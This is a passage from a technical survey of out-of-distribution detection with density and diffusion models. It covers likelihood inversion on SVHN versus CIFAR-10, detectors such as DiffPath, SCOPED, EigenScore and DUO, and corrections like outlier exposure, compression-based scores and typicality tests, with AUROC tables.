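*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to coloured noise, which can be stronger in some parts or frequencies of an image than in others. The network receives the noise covariance matrix Σ instead of a single variance, and the second loss matches the gradient of the energy with respect to Σ. A full matrix would be too large, so the noise varies in strength either by pixel or by frequency, which requires only one number per dimension.

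The extension is meant for image restoration. Reversing a known blur, for example, amplifies noise most at the frequencies the blur weakened, so deblurring amounts to removing coloured noise. One network can deblur images, fill in missing regions and increase resolution. Setting Σ to zero gives the density of clean images.

Coloured noise could also help researchers study the inversion, which restoration tests do not address. Strong noise at high frequencies alone would hide fine detail without disturbing coarse structure. Comparing densities with and without this noise would show how much of the advantage of simple images comes from fine detail. The noise would not remove an advantage that comes from low contrast in coarse structure.

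### Noise in the background of medical images

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler, 2025) uses noise on selected pixels to make density a better indicator of a network's mistakes. In one test, a network marks brain tumours in MRI scans. A separate diffusion model learns the joint density of a scan and its tumour mask, an image that labels each pixel as tumour or not. For a new scan, this model gives the joint density of the scan and the network's predicted mask. A low density should indicate that the prediction is unreliable.

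Background pixels carry little useful information but can dominate the density. Raonić and colleagues therefore replaced them with weak Gaussian noise when training the diffusion model. They added no noise at test time and did not give the model the noise level as an input. The noise limits how much density each background pixel can contribute, because the model can no longer learn that the pixel has one exact value.

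The tests used scans like those in training, scans of a different tumour type, a different kind of MRI scan, and slices from a different direction. The AUROC for separating large errors from small ones was 0.808. At the chosen threshold, the method flagged 74% of the worst cases, in which the predicted mask was empty or missed the tumour completely.

The detector failed when the model was retrained without the noise. The model gave many of its highest densities to predictions that missed the tumour entirely, and most of the predictions that the detector flagged had small errors. Raonić and colleagues explain that most mask pixels are not tumour, so a model trained on clean masks gives high density to an empty one. This resembles likelihood inversion, because the simplest possible mask gets a high density even when it is wrong.

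The evidence comes from one segmentation task, and Raonić and colleagues report the comparison as plots, without an AUROC for the version without noise. The test also measures detection of wrong predictions rather than of scans from unfamiliar sources, and a detector could do well at one and badly at the other. The method also requires labels for which training pixels are background, which the tumour masks supply but ordinary photographs lack.

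Their experiment with CIFAR-10 and SVHN gives a further reason for caution. The diffusion model learned the joint density of an image and its class label, which they supplied as an extra image channel filled with one value. When they filled this channel with the classifier's most probable label at test time, SVHN generally received higher density than CIFAR-10. They then drew each pixel's label at random from the classifier's predicted probabilities, so an uncertain prediction produced a noisy channel. SVHN no longer had generally higher density, but the densities of the two datasets still overlapped clearly.

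The sets separated better when Raonić and colleagues kept only the CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly and with at least 90% confidence. A deployed detector could check the confidence but not the correctness, which requires the true label. The noise in this experiment also came from the classifier's uncertainty at test time, so the result does not show that training noise corrects the density of the images. Raonić and colleagues had left the background pixels in photographs unchanged, and they conclude that better separation would require reducing the influence of background pixels.

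## Diffusion models as detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A diffusion model trains on images at every noise level, from almost clean to pure noise, yet diffusion models' densities show likelihood inversion about as strongly as Glow's. Training with noise is therefore not enough to correct it. The networks can still be useful for detection, because their behaviour at separate noise levels contains information that a single density value loses. Most detectors of this kind also fit a small second model to the network's output on familiar images, so their results depend on more than the training noise.

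### The density of clean images

The usual bound on a diffusion model's density adds up the cost of each denoising step. Let x₀ be the image and x₁, …, x_T increasingly noisy versions of it, with q for the known noising process and p for the model. Then

−log p(x₀) ≤ E[−log p(x₀ | x₁)] + KL(q(x_T | x₀) ‖ p(x_T)) + Σ E[KL(q(x_k | x_{k+1}, x₀) ‖ p(x_k | x_{k+1}))].

The first term is the cost of recovering the exact pixel values from the least noisy version, and the second is close to zero if x_T is almost pure noise. Each term in the sum compares the network's denoising step with the ideal step given the clean image. In standard models both steps are Gaussian with the same variance, so the term is proportional to the squared error of the network's estimate of the clean image. With many small steps, and noise of standard deviation σ added to an image of constant contrast, the sum approaches

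∫ σ^(−3) E‖x − D(x + σε)‖² dσ,

where D is the denoiser and ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. The bound is therefore a weighted total of reconstruction errors, with the largest weights at the lowest noise levels.

The other method follows the probability-flow path, dx/dt = v(x, t), from the image to noise and uses

log p(x₀) = log p_T(x_T) + ∫ ∇·v dt.

The integral of the divergence ∇·v measures how much the path expands space, like the volume term of an ordinary flow.

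*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) tested detection with the bound, using 1,000 network evaluations per image. The table gives AUROC values. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and Textures contains photographs of surfaces and patterns.

| Trained on | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | CIFAR-100 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
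| CIFAR-10 | 0.091 | – | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.609 |
| SVHN | – | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| CelebA | 0.105 | 0.814 | – | 0.786 | 0.809 |

As before, images of house numbers receive higher density than photographs or faces, and the model trained on house numbers looks like an excellent detector. Training at all noise levels did not remove the inversion.

Training with noise also leaves the density sensitive to corruption. *The Signal in the Noise* used the density of a flow-matching model to separate clean CIFAR-10 photographs from corrupted ones. The AUROC was 1.00 for Gaussian noise, 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for reduced contrast, the same pattern as in the earlier tests of corrupted photographs.

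In the Gaussian example with coarse and fine directions, removing fine detail raises the log-density by 0.5 nats per fine direction. The integral above splits this gain by noise level. For a direction with variance s², levels below σ contribute a fraction σ² / (s² + σ²) of the gain, so when s = 0.01, levels below 0.03 contribute 90%. Lowering coarse contrast raises the density mainly through noise levels around 1. A detector that examines the levels separately can distinguish these two changes, even if they raise the total density equally.

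### A cascaded model with a two-sided test

A better diffusion likelihood might still help. Li and colleagues split each image into several scales and trained a cascade of diffusion models, one per scale. In their wavelet version, each 2 × 2 block of pixels becomes one value for its overall brightness and three for its horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences. The same operation then repeats on the brightness values. It doesn't stretch or shrink the space of images, so the density of the pieces equals the density of the original image:

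log p(x) = log p(z₁) + Σ log p(z_s | coarser scales).

Here z₁ is the coarsest scale and each later z_s adds finer detail. A second version uses a Laplacian pyramid, which stores the difference between an image and a smoothed copy at each scale. The wavelet version reached 2.35 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.49 for the variational diffusion model (VDM).

For detection, Li and colleagues put their likelihood bound into a two-sided typicality test. They list these AUROC values for models trained on CIFAR-10.

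| OOD images | VDM | Laplacian cascade | Wavelet cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| A single flat colour | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random pixel values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Flat and random images are easy for a two-sided test because their densities lie far outside the normal range, on opposite sides. The SVHN result is more informative, but it doesn't show that the cascade gives house numbers lower density than photographs. In *The Signal in the Noise*, switching from plain likelihood to a typicality test raised one flow-matching model's AUROC on this pair from 0.105 to 0.790, without any change to the model. A two-sided test can therefore produce a value like 0.74 even if the model still gives house numbers higher density than photographs.

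### Score lengths at ten noise levels

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the density with ten measurements of its slope. Their method works as follows:

1. Train one network on familiar images to estimate the score at ten noise levels, from 0.01 to 1 for pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. For each training image, compute the length of the score at every level. This gives ten numbers per image.
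3. Fit a simple model to these sets of ten numbers.
4. Flag a new image if its ten numbers are unusual under that model.

The last step tests only whether the score lengths resemble those of familiar images, so a long score doesn't necessarily mean that an image is unfamiliar.

One noise level is not enough because the score can be small in regions of low density. Mahmood and colleagues illustrate this in one dimension, with familiar data around 10 and a small separate peak of density around 50. The slope is zero at the top of the small peak, just as it is at the top of the main one. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 flattens the small peak but doesn't spread the main one far enough to reach the points around 50. At a standard deviation of 20, the main peak reaches them, and the score there points clearly towards the familiar data. However, that much noise also blurs the difference between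 familiar points and outliers close to them, so lower noise levels detect those outliers better.

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.955 when the second model was a mixture of Gaussians, 0.967 when it was a small flow, and 0.991 when it measured the distance to the nearest training examples. All three used the same score network, so the choice of second model made a noticeable difference. Using ten noise levels worked better than using three or only the largest.

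Mahmood and colleagues also tested brain scans, using scans of children aged 9 to 11 as the familiar set. The AUROC for scans of younger children fell from 0.999 at age 1 to 0.950 at age 6. A good detector should show this decline, since the older brains look more like the familiar ones. But the scans came from two different studies, so some of the separation may reflect differences in scanning.

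### Reconstruction error

A more direct use of a denoiser is to damage an image, repair it with the network and measure how much the result differs from the original. A network trained on familiar images should repair those best. Heng and colleagues describe two such detectors. DDPM-OOD adds noise, removes it with the diffusion model and measures how similar the result looks to the original. LMD hides part of the image and has the model fill the gap, and repeats this several times.

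*Beyond Penalization* (2026) applies the approach outside images, using reconstruction error to flag unfamiliar states and actions in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a decision-making system from recorded behaviour. It samples several noise levels at random because each removes a different amount of information.

The difficulty is that some inputs are easy to denoise whatever the network trained on. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, separate this effect from unfamiliarity. Let P be the familiar source and Q the OOD source. At a given noise level, using the best denoiser for P on both,

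average error on Q − average error on P = (lowest possible error on Q − lowest possible error on P) + mismatch.

The mismatch is the extra error from using P's denoiser on images from Q, and it is never negative. The difference in brackets is negative if images from Q are easier to denoise than images from P. If it is negative enough to outweigh the mismatch, the OOD images have the lower reconstruction error.

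The earlier Gaussian example shows the inversion. Let P have variance 1 in every direction and Q variance 0.25, and add noise of variance 1. The best denoiser for P halves every noisy value. Its average squared error per dimension is 0.5 on P and 0.3125 on Q. The best denoiser for Q would have an error of 0.2 on Q, which is 0.3 lower than the best possible error on P. Using P's denoiser on Q adds only 0.1125 to that 0.2, so the error on Q is still lower than on P.

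This mirrors the entropy identity for densities, as one would expect when the density bound is itself a weighted total of reconstruction errors.

Javid and colleagues estimated the terms with trained networks, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as familiar sets and SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers, as the unfamiliar set. House numbers were easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage, so their squared reconstruction error was lower than that of the familiar images in both cases. Detectors that measure visual similarity, such as DDPM-OOD, can behave differently.

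### The path from image to noise

DiffPath, the detector that Heng and colleagues propose, follows an image along the probability-flow path to noise but doesn't compute its density. Instead it measures how fast the image changes along the way and how sharply the path bends:

1. Take one pretrained diffusion model, which need not have trained on the familiar images.
2. Move the image towards noise in ten steps, recording the noise that the network predicts at each step. This prediction gives the speed of the path.
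3. Subtract successive predictions to estimate the path's curvature.
4. Raise the values of the predictions to the first, second and third powers and add each set up over all pixels and steps. Do the same for the curvature. This gives six numbers per image.
5. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the six numbers for the familiar training images, and flag images that are improbable under it.

A simpler version uses only the total length of the curvature vectors. It can't distinguish a CIFAR-10 photograph from its negative, because reversing the sign of every pixel value reverses the path without changing its shape. Its AUROC on this test was 0.500, compared with 0.994 for the six numbers, some of which keep the sign.

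Heng and colleagues motivate the method with a theorem that expresses the KL divergence between two distributions in terms of the difference between their scores along the path. The theorem suggests that the path statistics of two sets will differ, but it doesn't determine which set will have the higher values. The second model in step 5 solves this by learning the normal range of these statistics.

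They also found that such tests can go wrong when one dataset is blurrier than the other. Their ImageNet network takes 64 × 64 pixel images, so they had to enlarge CIFAR-10 photographs, which blurred them. CelebA faces started out larger and stayed sharp. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.999, but this came from the difference in blur. It fell to 0.502 when they shrank the faces to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged both sets in the same way.

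Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, reduce the cost by examining just two noise levels. At each level they compute

T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x),

where κ(x) is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p. Averaged over the distribution p, the numerator and denominator are equal, so T should be close to 1 for typical inputs. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, T is the squared distance from the origin divided by 3,072. Familiar draws then have T = 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.026, and draws with variance 0.25 have T near 0.25. SCOPED is thus a kind of typicality test that needs no density. Real networks don't give values close to 1 reliably, so Barkley and colleagues learn the normal range of T from familiar images at both levels and use the more unusual of the two results.

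SCOPED uses the same CelebA network and image preparation as DiffPath, so the two papers' results are comparable. The table gives AUROC values, and its last row gives the number of network evaluations per image. Every column except SCOPED comes from Heng and colleagues.

| Familiar and OOD sets | Score lengths | DDPM-OOD | LMD | DiffPath | SCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.957 | 0.390 | 0.992 | 0.910 | 0.814 |
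| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 1.000 | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.897 | 0.940 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.615 | 0.536 | 0.604 | 0.590 | 0.477 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.976 | 0.951 | 0.919 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| SVHN, CelebA | 0.995 | 0.986 | 0.890 | 0.979 | 0.996 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-100 | 0.980 | 0.945 | 0.881 | 0.953 | 0.959 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.910 | 0.795 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.925 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.996 | 0.636 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
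| CelebA, CIFAR-100 | 0.927 | 0.778 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.962 |
| Average | 0.928 | 0.742 | 0.868 | 0.918 | 0.892 |
| Evaluations | 10 | 350 | 10,000 | 10 | about 4 |

Plain diffusion likelihood averages 0.652 on these nine pairs. Every detector in the table does better, and the oldest, which uses score lengths, does best. DDPM-OOD still ranks house numbers and CIFAR-10 in the wrong order, as the decomposition of reconstruction error suggests it might. None of the methods is much use for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, whose images differ in subject but hardly in texture or detail.

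SCOPED's performance depends a good deal on the noise level. When Barkley and colleagues choose the best single level for each pair, which requires OOD examples, the average rises from 0.892 to 0.944, and CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rises from 0.477 to 0.768. Some levels evidently contain useful information, but a user wouldn't know in advance which ones.

### Testing the latent noise

A flow-matching model also carries images to noise along a deterministic path. For familiar images, the end point should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. Osada and colleagues had already shown that its distance from the origin can fail to identify house numbers. *The Signal in the Noise* tests the individual values instead. A CIFAR-10 image gives 3,072 of them, enough for a statistical test on a single image:

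1. Carry the image to its latent point.
2. Compare the distribution of the 3,072 values with a standard Gaussian, using the Anderson-Darling statistic.
3. Compute the power spectrum of the values. For independent noise, its standard deviation should equal its mean, and a higher ratio reveals patterns.
4. Convert both results to percentiles among held-out familiar images, and use the higher one.

An operator can set the false-alarm rate without OOD examples because the percentiles come from familiar images. The table compares this test with the same model's density.

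| Training set | OOD set | Density | Latent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.986 |

These results most clearly separate the network's effect from the detector's. The network is the same within each row, so the whole improvement comes from how the detector uses it.

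The test also detects corrupted photographs more consistently than density does. Its AUROC averages 0.85 over the 19 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C, compared with 0.59 for density. It scores 0.75 for Gaussian blur, 0.97 for JPEG compression, and 0.91 for Gaussian noise, where density does slightly better at 1.00. Its lowest score is 0.60, for reduced contrast.

The test fails mainly on images with plain backgrounds. The network doesn't fully turn large areas of one colour into noise, even in CIFAR-10 photographs, so the test flags some familiar images for the same reason it flags unfamiliar ones.

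DiffPath seems to start from the opposite observation, that a diffusion model maps unfamiliar images to something close to Gaussian noise. But Heng and colleagues add that traces of the original image sometimes remain at the end of the path. The latent test checks for such traces.

### The denoiser's uncertainty

Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one. The denoiser returns their average, and their covariance measures how uncertain that average is. For noise added without shrinking the image, the two are related by

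Cov[x | y] = σ² ∂D(y)/∂y,

so a detector can estimate the uncertainty by changing the noisy image y slightly and watching how the output moves. Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EigenScore*, estimate the largest eigenvalues of this covariance, which give the variance in the most uncertain directions. They add these up at several noise levels, after standardising each level with familiar images, and treat a high total as a sign of unfamiliarity.

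They justify this by arguing that a denoiser's error must on average be larger on OOD images than on familiar ones. They prove only that a denoiser for familiar images does worse on OOD images than a denoiser made for those images would. In the Gaussian example above, the familiar-data denoiser has an error of 0.3125 on OOD data, which is more than the 0.2 of a denoiser made for that data but less than its own error of 0.5 on familiar data. The covariance wouldn't help in that example either, because a Gaussian denoiser responds in the same way to every input.

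It can help when the familiar data form separate groups. Javid and colleagues analyse familiar data on two parallel sheets, with unfamiliar data midway between them. In one dimension, this becomes familiar points at −1 and 1 and an unfamiliar point at 0. The table gives the error and variance of the best denoiser for the familiar points, averaged over the noise.

| Noise σ | Error, familiar | Error, OOD | Variance, familiar | Variance, OOD |
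|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

With weak noise, the denoiser can usually recover the familiar point that a noisy value came from, so its error is low for familiar points and high for the OOD one. With strong noise it can't, and it returns a value near 0. This happens to be right for the OOD point, so the error is now lower for that point than for the familiar ones. The variance still ranks the points correctly, but by a small margin.

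Shoushtari and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.869 over twelve pairs of photographic image sets, but the result depends on the settings. When every pair used the same five noise levels and three eigenvalues, the average was 0.834, compared with 0.652 for squared reconstruction error. Using ten noise levels lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.778 to 0.627. Very strong noise leaves little trace of the input, so the covariance approaches that of the training set for every image.

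Javid and colleagues combine reconstruction error with a related measure of sensitivity in their own detector, DUO:

1. Add noise to the image, denoise it and record the squared error.
2. Shift the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and record how the values in one intermediate layer of the network change. The three largest eigenvalues of these changes measure the layer's sensitivity.
3. Standardise both measurements using held-out familiar images and take a weighted sum.

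They use an intermediate layer because later layers can cancel differences that earlier ones detect. In the SVHN pairs they tested, sensitivity at the output was either nearly the same for house numbers as for familiar images or lower, while sensitivity inside the network was higher for house numbers. Without using OOD data, they choose the layer that best separates familiar images from rotated and flipped copies.

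The table gives the AUROC values that Javid and colleagues report.

| Familiar set | OOD set | DDPM-OOD | DiffPath | EigenScore | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.992 | 0.964 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.618 | 0.554 | 0.880 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.986 |
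| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.642 | 0.885 | 0.873 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.462 | 0.475 | 0.642 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.887 | 0.427 | 0.544 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.870 | 0.724 | 0.661 | 0.839 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.919 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.972 | 0.941 | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.328 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| Average | | 0.817 | 0.784 | 0.838 | 0.897 |

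DUO has the best average and takes 0.28 seconds per image, which makes it more than 30 times as fast as EigenScore. It reached 0.999 with high-resolution faces as the familiar set and animal faces or microscope images as the OOD sets. CIFAR-100 remains difficult as a familiar set, probably because its 100 classes cover so much variety.

These numbers are inconsistent with those in the previous comparison. DDPM-OOD scores 0.944 here for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but only 0.390 in the tests by Heng and colleagues. Plain diffusion likelihood scores 0.545 on the same pair here and 0.091 there. DiffPath falls from 0.979 to 0.328 for SVHN against CelebA. The two groups evidently ran the methods under different conditions, so ranking DUO against the 0.928 for score lengths would be a mistake. The EigenScore and DUO papers also share an author and most of their baseline values, so they only weakly confirm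 each other.

### How much the training noise contributes

Heng and colleagues tested DiffPath with networks trained on different image sets and with an untrained network. The untrained network averaged 0.501 over twelve pairs, no better than guessing, so the measurements depend on something the network learns. But the network doesn't have to be trained on the familiar images. A network trained on ImageNet averaged 0.850, about the same as one trained on CIFAR-10 (0.853) or SVHN (0.838). The CelebA network averaged 0.931, mostly because it did better on pairs that include faces.

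In these tests, the diffusion network provides general measurements of images, and the small model fitted afterwards determines what counts as familiar. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, the path statistics score 0.939 against SVHN, compared with 0.091 for the likelihood of a diffusion model trained on the same photographs. Against CelebA, however, the path statistics score 0.484, somewhat worse than the 0.574 for likelihood.

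A network may not need to train at many noise levels to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* fits a second model to several statistics of Glow, whose only training noise is dequantization. In the results listed by Heng and colleagues, this method has an average AUROC of 0.928 over the same nine pairs as the first detector comparison, the same as score lengths. The images in those tests may have been easier to separate. When *The Signal in the Noise* applied a version of the method to its flow-matching model, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA was 0.432, compared with 0.995 in the original results.

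A cleaner experiment would train the same network with and without the higher noise levels and fit the same detector to both. Mahmood and colleagues came closest with a test that varied the number of noise levels. They found that a fitted detector works better with several noise levels, but they trained all the networks in that test with noise.

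## Outlier training and corrected detection statistics

Other remedies for likelihood inversion do not depend on noisy training data. A few change the training so that the model assigns less density to unfamiliar images. Most keep an ordinary density model and change the detection statistic, either by adjusting the log-density or by testing a different property of the input.

### Training on outliers

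The most direct remedy is to give the model examples of images that should have low density. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced this as outlier exposure in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018). For density models, they pair a familiar image x_in with an image x_out from a separate collection of outliers and add a margin loss:

max(0, m + log p(x_out) − log p(x_in)).

The loss is zero once the outlier's log-density is at least m below the familiar image's. The method directly trains the model to rank familiar images above outliers and requires no assumption about why the inversion occurs. It need not reduce the likelihood of familiar images much either, since Zhang and colleagues' PixelCNN++ still fitted them well after learning to give chosen OOD images low density.

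*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) lists AUROCs for outlier exposure with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. Density models trained with outlier exposure score 0.758 on SVHN and 0.685 on CIFAR-100, while the paper's own PixelCNN++, trained without outliers, scores 0.083 and 0.526. Outlier exposure therefore corrects the inversion on SVHN, but an SVHN house number still gets a higher density than a CIFAR-10 image in about a quarter of random pairs. Outlier exposure works much better in a classifier, which scores 0.984 on SVHN and 0.933 on CIFAR-100.

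The result depends on which outliers are used in training, because the margin loss has no effect on images that already have low density. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and the outliers have variance 4, like noisy or cluttered pictures. Their average log-density is already 4,608 nats below that of familiar images. Unless the margin is close to that size, the loss is zero from the start and training on these outliers doesn't change the model. Simple images with variance 0.25 still have an average log-density 1,152 nats above that of familiar images. The outlier collection has to include simple images for training to correct this.

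### Changing the prior or the frequencies

A flow's Gaussian prior covers one connected region, but many image sets consist of separate groups. A smooth invertible map can't split a connected region, so some density remains between the groups. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019) argue in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* that this mismatch contributes to the inversion.

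A small flow trained on points from two separate Gaussians in the plane gave familiar points an average log-density of −3.25. OOD points near the origin, which hardly overlapped with either group, averaged −4.87. With a two-peaked prior instead, the OOD average fell to −40.11.

For images, they fix a prior with several peaks and assign each training image to a peak before training, using class labels or an automatic grouping of similar images. The model then computes a test image's density using the whole mixture of peaks. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits under models trained on one or two classes of FashionMNIST. Higher values mean lower density.

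| Training images | Prior | VAE | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trousers and sneakers | One peak | 1,648 | 1,372 |
| Trousers | One peak | 1,977 | 1,792 |
| Sneakers | One peak | 1,578 | 1,595 |
| Trousers and sneakers | Two peaks | 2,822 | 2,680 |

Training on a single class lowers the density of digits much less than the two-peaked prior does, so the benefit does not come simply from each peak having less varied images to fit. In Glow, the two peaks are 100 units apart along one latent coordinate, so a digit halfway between them loses 50²/2 = 1,250 nats of log-density from that coordinate alone. If the table's values are in nats, that loss accounts for nearly all of the increase of 1,308.

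The method works less well on more varied images. Even a single CIFAR-10 class was too diverse, so Kamoi and Kobayashi split two classes into four clusters each and trained on one cluster from each class. The two-peaked prior lowered the density assigned to SVHN images, but only slightly in Glow. They conclude that the method is hard to apply to complex data.

*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (Cai and Li, 2022) instead targets the influence of backgrounds on density. The method adds high-frequency image information to training to direct the model towards image content. It improved detection with VAEs, Glow and PixelCNN++. On a large benchmark, its AUROC was 10.7 points higher than that of likelihood regret, a much slower method that refits part of a VAE to each test image.

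### Subtracting the compressed file size

If simple images have high density because they take few bits to describe, their file size indicates how much of that density to discount. Serrà and colleagues use the statistic

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x),

where L(x) is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits, divided by the number of pixel values D. A high S indicates an unfamiliar image. The compressor acts as a second density model, with p₀(x) = 2^(−D·L(x)). S is therefore a likelihood ratio like that of Ren and colleagues, except that an image format replaces the noise-trained model. Nothing needs extra training or tuning, and each image requires one density evaluation and one compression.

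The correction addresses the effect of image complexity on density. Across 12 image sets, log-density under models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with compressed size at −0.90 to −0.96. The sets range from single-colour images to random noise, which makes a strong correlation likely. Stronger evidence is that compressed size alone has an AUROC of 0.077 for SVHN, almost the same as the 0.083 for density.

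The table shows how the correction, which uses the FLIF image format, changes AUROC for models trained on CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| OOD set | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
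| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

The gain is largest for images of house numbers, which are much simpler than the CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-100 is about as complex as CIFAR-10, so there is little to correct, and PixelCNN++ remains close to chance at telling the two apart.

The AUROC can depend heavily on the choice of compressor. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC for MNIST is 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, however, JPEG2000 does best, with 0.974.

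Serrà and colleagues also suggest that larger density models make the correction more reliable, but their evidence is doubtful. In their size comparison, which they describe as using PNG throughout, the AUROC for SVHN rises from 0.783 with a medium-sized Glow to 0.950 with the largest. Elsewhere, the paper reports 0.787 for the largest model with PNG and 0.950 with FLIF. The apparent effect of size therefore probably comes from using FLIF instead of PNG for the largest model.

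Subtracting file size can also make detection worse when the unfamiliar images are more complex than the familiar ones. Kim and Yoon tested the correction with PNG compression on a ResFlow model trained on MNIST. Density alone detected FashionMNIST with an AUROC of 0.979, but the corrected statistic scored only 0.341. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* reports a similar failure on synthetic data, where the OOD images were slightly harder to compress.

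Lu and colleagues object that the correction may improve detection without removing the preference for simple images. They combined Glow's log-density with a JPEG-based correction and ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the result. The ranking still correlated at 0.96 with JPEG simplicity and at 0.98 with the density ranking of PixelCNN++.

Both findings can be true, because AUROC compares images from two sets while this correlation compares images within one set. Suppose a correction moves nearly all house numbers below the photographs without changing the order of the photographs. The AUROC will be close to 1, but simple photographs will still rank above complex ones. A detector built on this statistic would raise most of its false alarms on complex photographs.

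It is less clear how far the 0.96 applies to the original method. Lu and colleagues give neither a formula for their correction nor its AUROC. They define JPEG complexity as negative file size, so adding it to the log-density would strengthen the preference for simple images instead of cancelling it. JPEG also discards information, whereas Serrà and colleagues require lossless compression so that file size corresponds to a probability.

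### Typicality tests

Typicality tests address the mismatch between a distribution's typical set and its region of highest density, so they reject unusually high log-densities as well as low ones. Nalisnick and colleagues designed theirs for a batch of M inputs from the same source:

1. Average the negative log-density over the training images to estimate the model's entropy H.
2. Draw 50 random batches of M held-out familiar images and measure how far each batch's average is from H.
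3. Set the threshold ε at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Flag a new batch if |−(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H| > ε.

An operator can do the first three steps in advance. A new batch then requires only one density evaluation per image and an average.

H can also be estimated from the model's own samples, which is closer to the definition of the typical set. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged none of the 25-image batches of NotMNIST letters using this estimate, but all of them using the estimate from training images. The version that worked therefore checks whether a batch has the same average density as the training data, not whether it resembles the model's samples.

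Averaging makes small differences easier to detect. If the OOD images' average log-density differs from the familiar average by Δ, and individual images vary with standard deviation s, the average of M images varies by only s/√M. For Glow, the shares of batches flagged were:

| Trained on | Batches from | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
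| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

These percentages are the shares of image batches that the typicality test flagged, not AUROCs. Serrà and colleagues list 0.420 as the test's AUROC on SVHN, but that figure matches the share of two-image batches it flagged.

Larger batches do not help when Δ is close to zero. With Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR images had an average log-density closer to the training average than new faces did, so the test could not reject the CIFAR images without also rejecting faces. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST had the same problem with NotMNIST, where the test flagged only 1% of batches even at M = 25.

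A batch must also come from one source. If it mixes house numbers with cluttered pictures, the high log-densities of the house numbers can cancel out the low log-densities of the cluttered pictures. A service that receives single inputs from anonymous users has no suitable batches.

For a single image, the statistic is the distance between its log-density and the average log-density of familiar images. Serrà and colleagues tested it with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. It scored 0.845 on SVHN but 0.458 on CelebA, where plain density scored 0.621. Faces tend to have somewhat lower density than CIFAR-10 photographs, but most fall within the photographs' wide range. The two-sided test therefore loses the one-sided rule's small advantage and flags CIFAR-10 photographs at both extremes of density.

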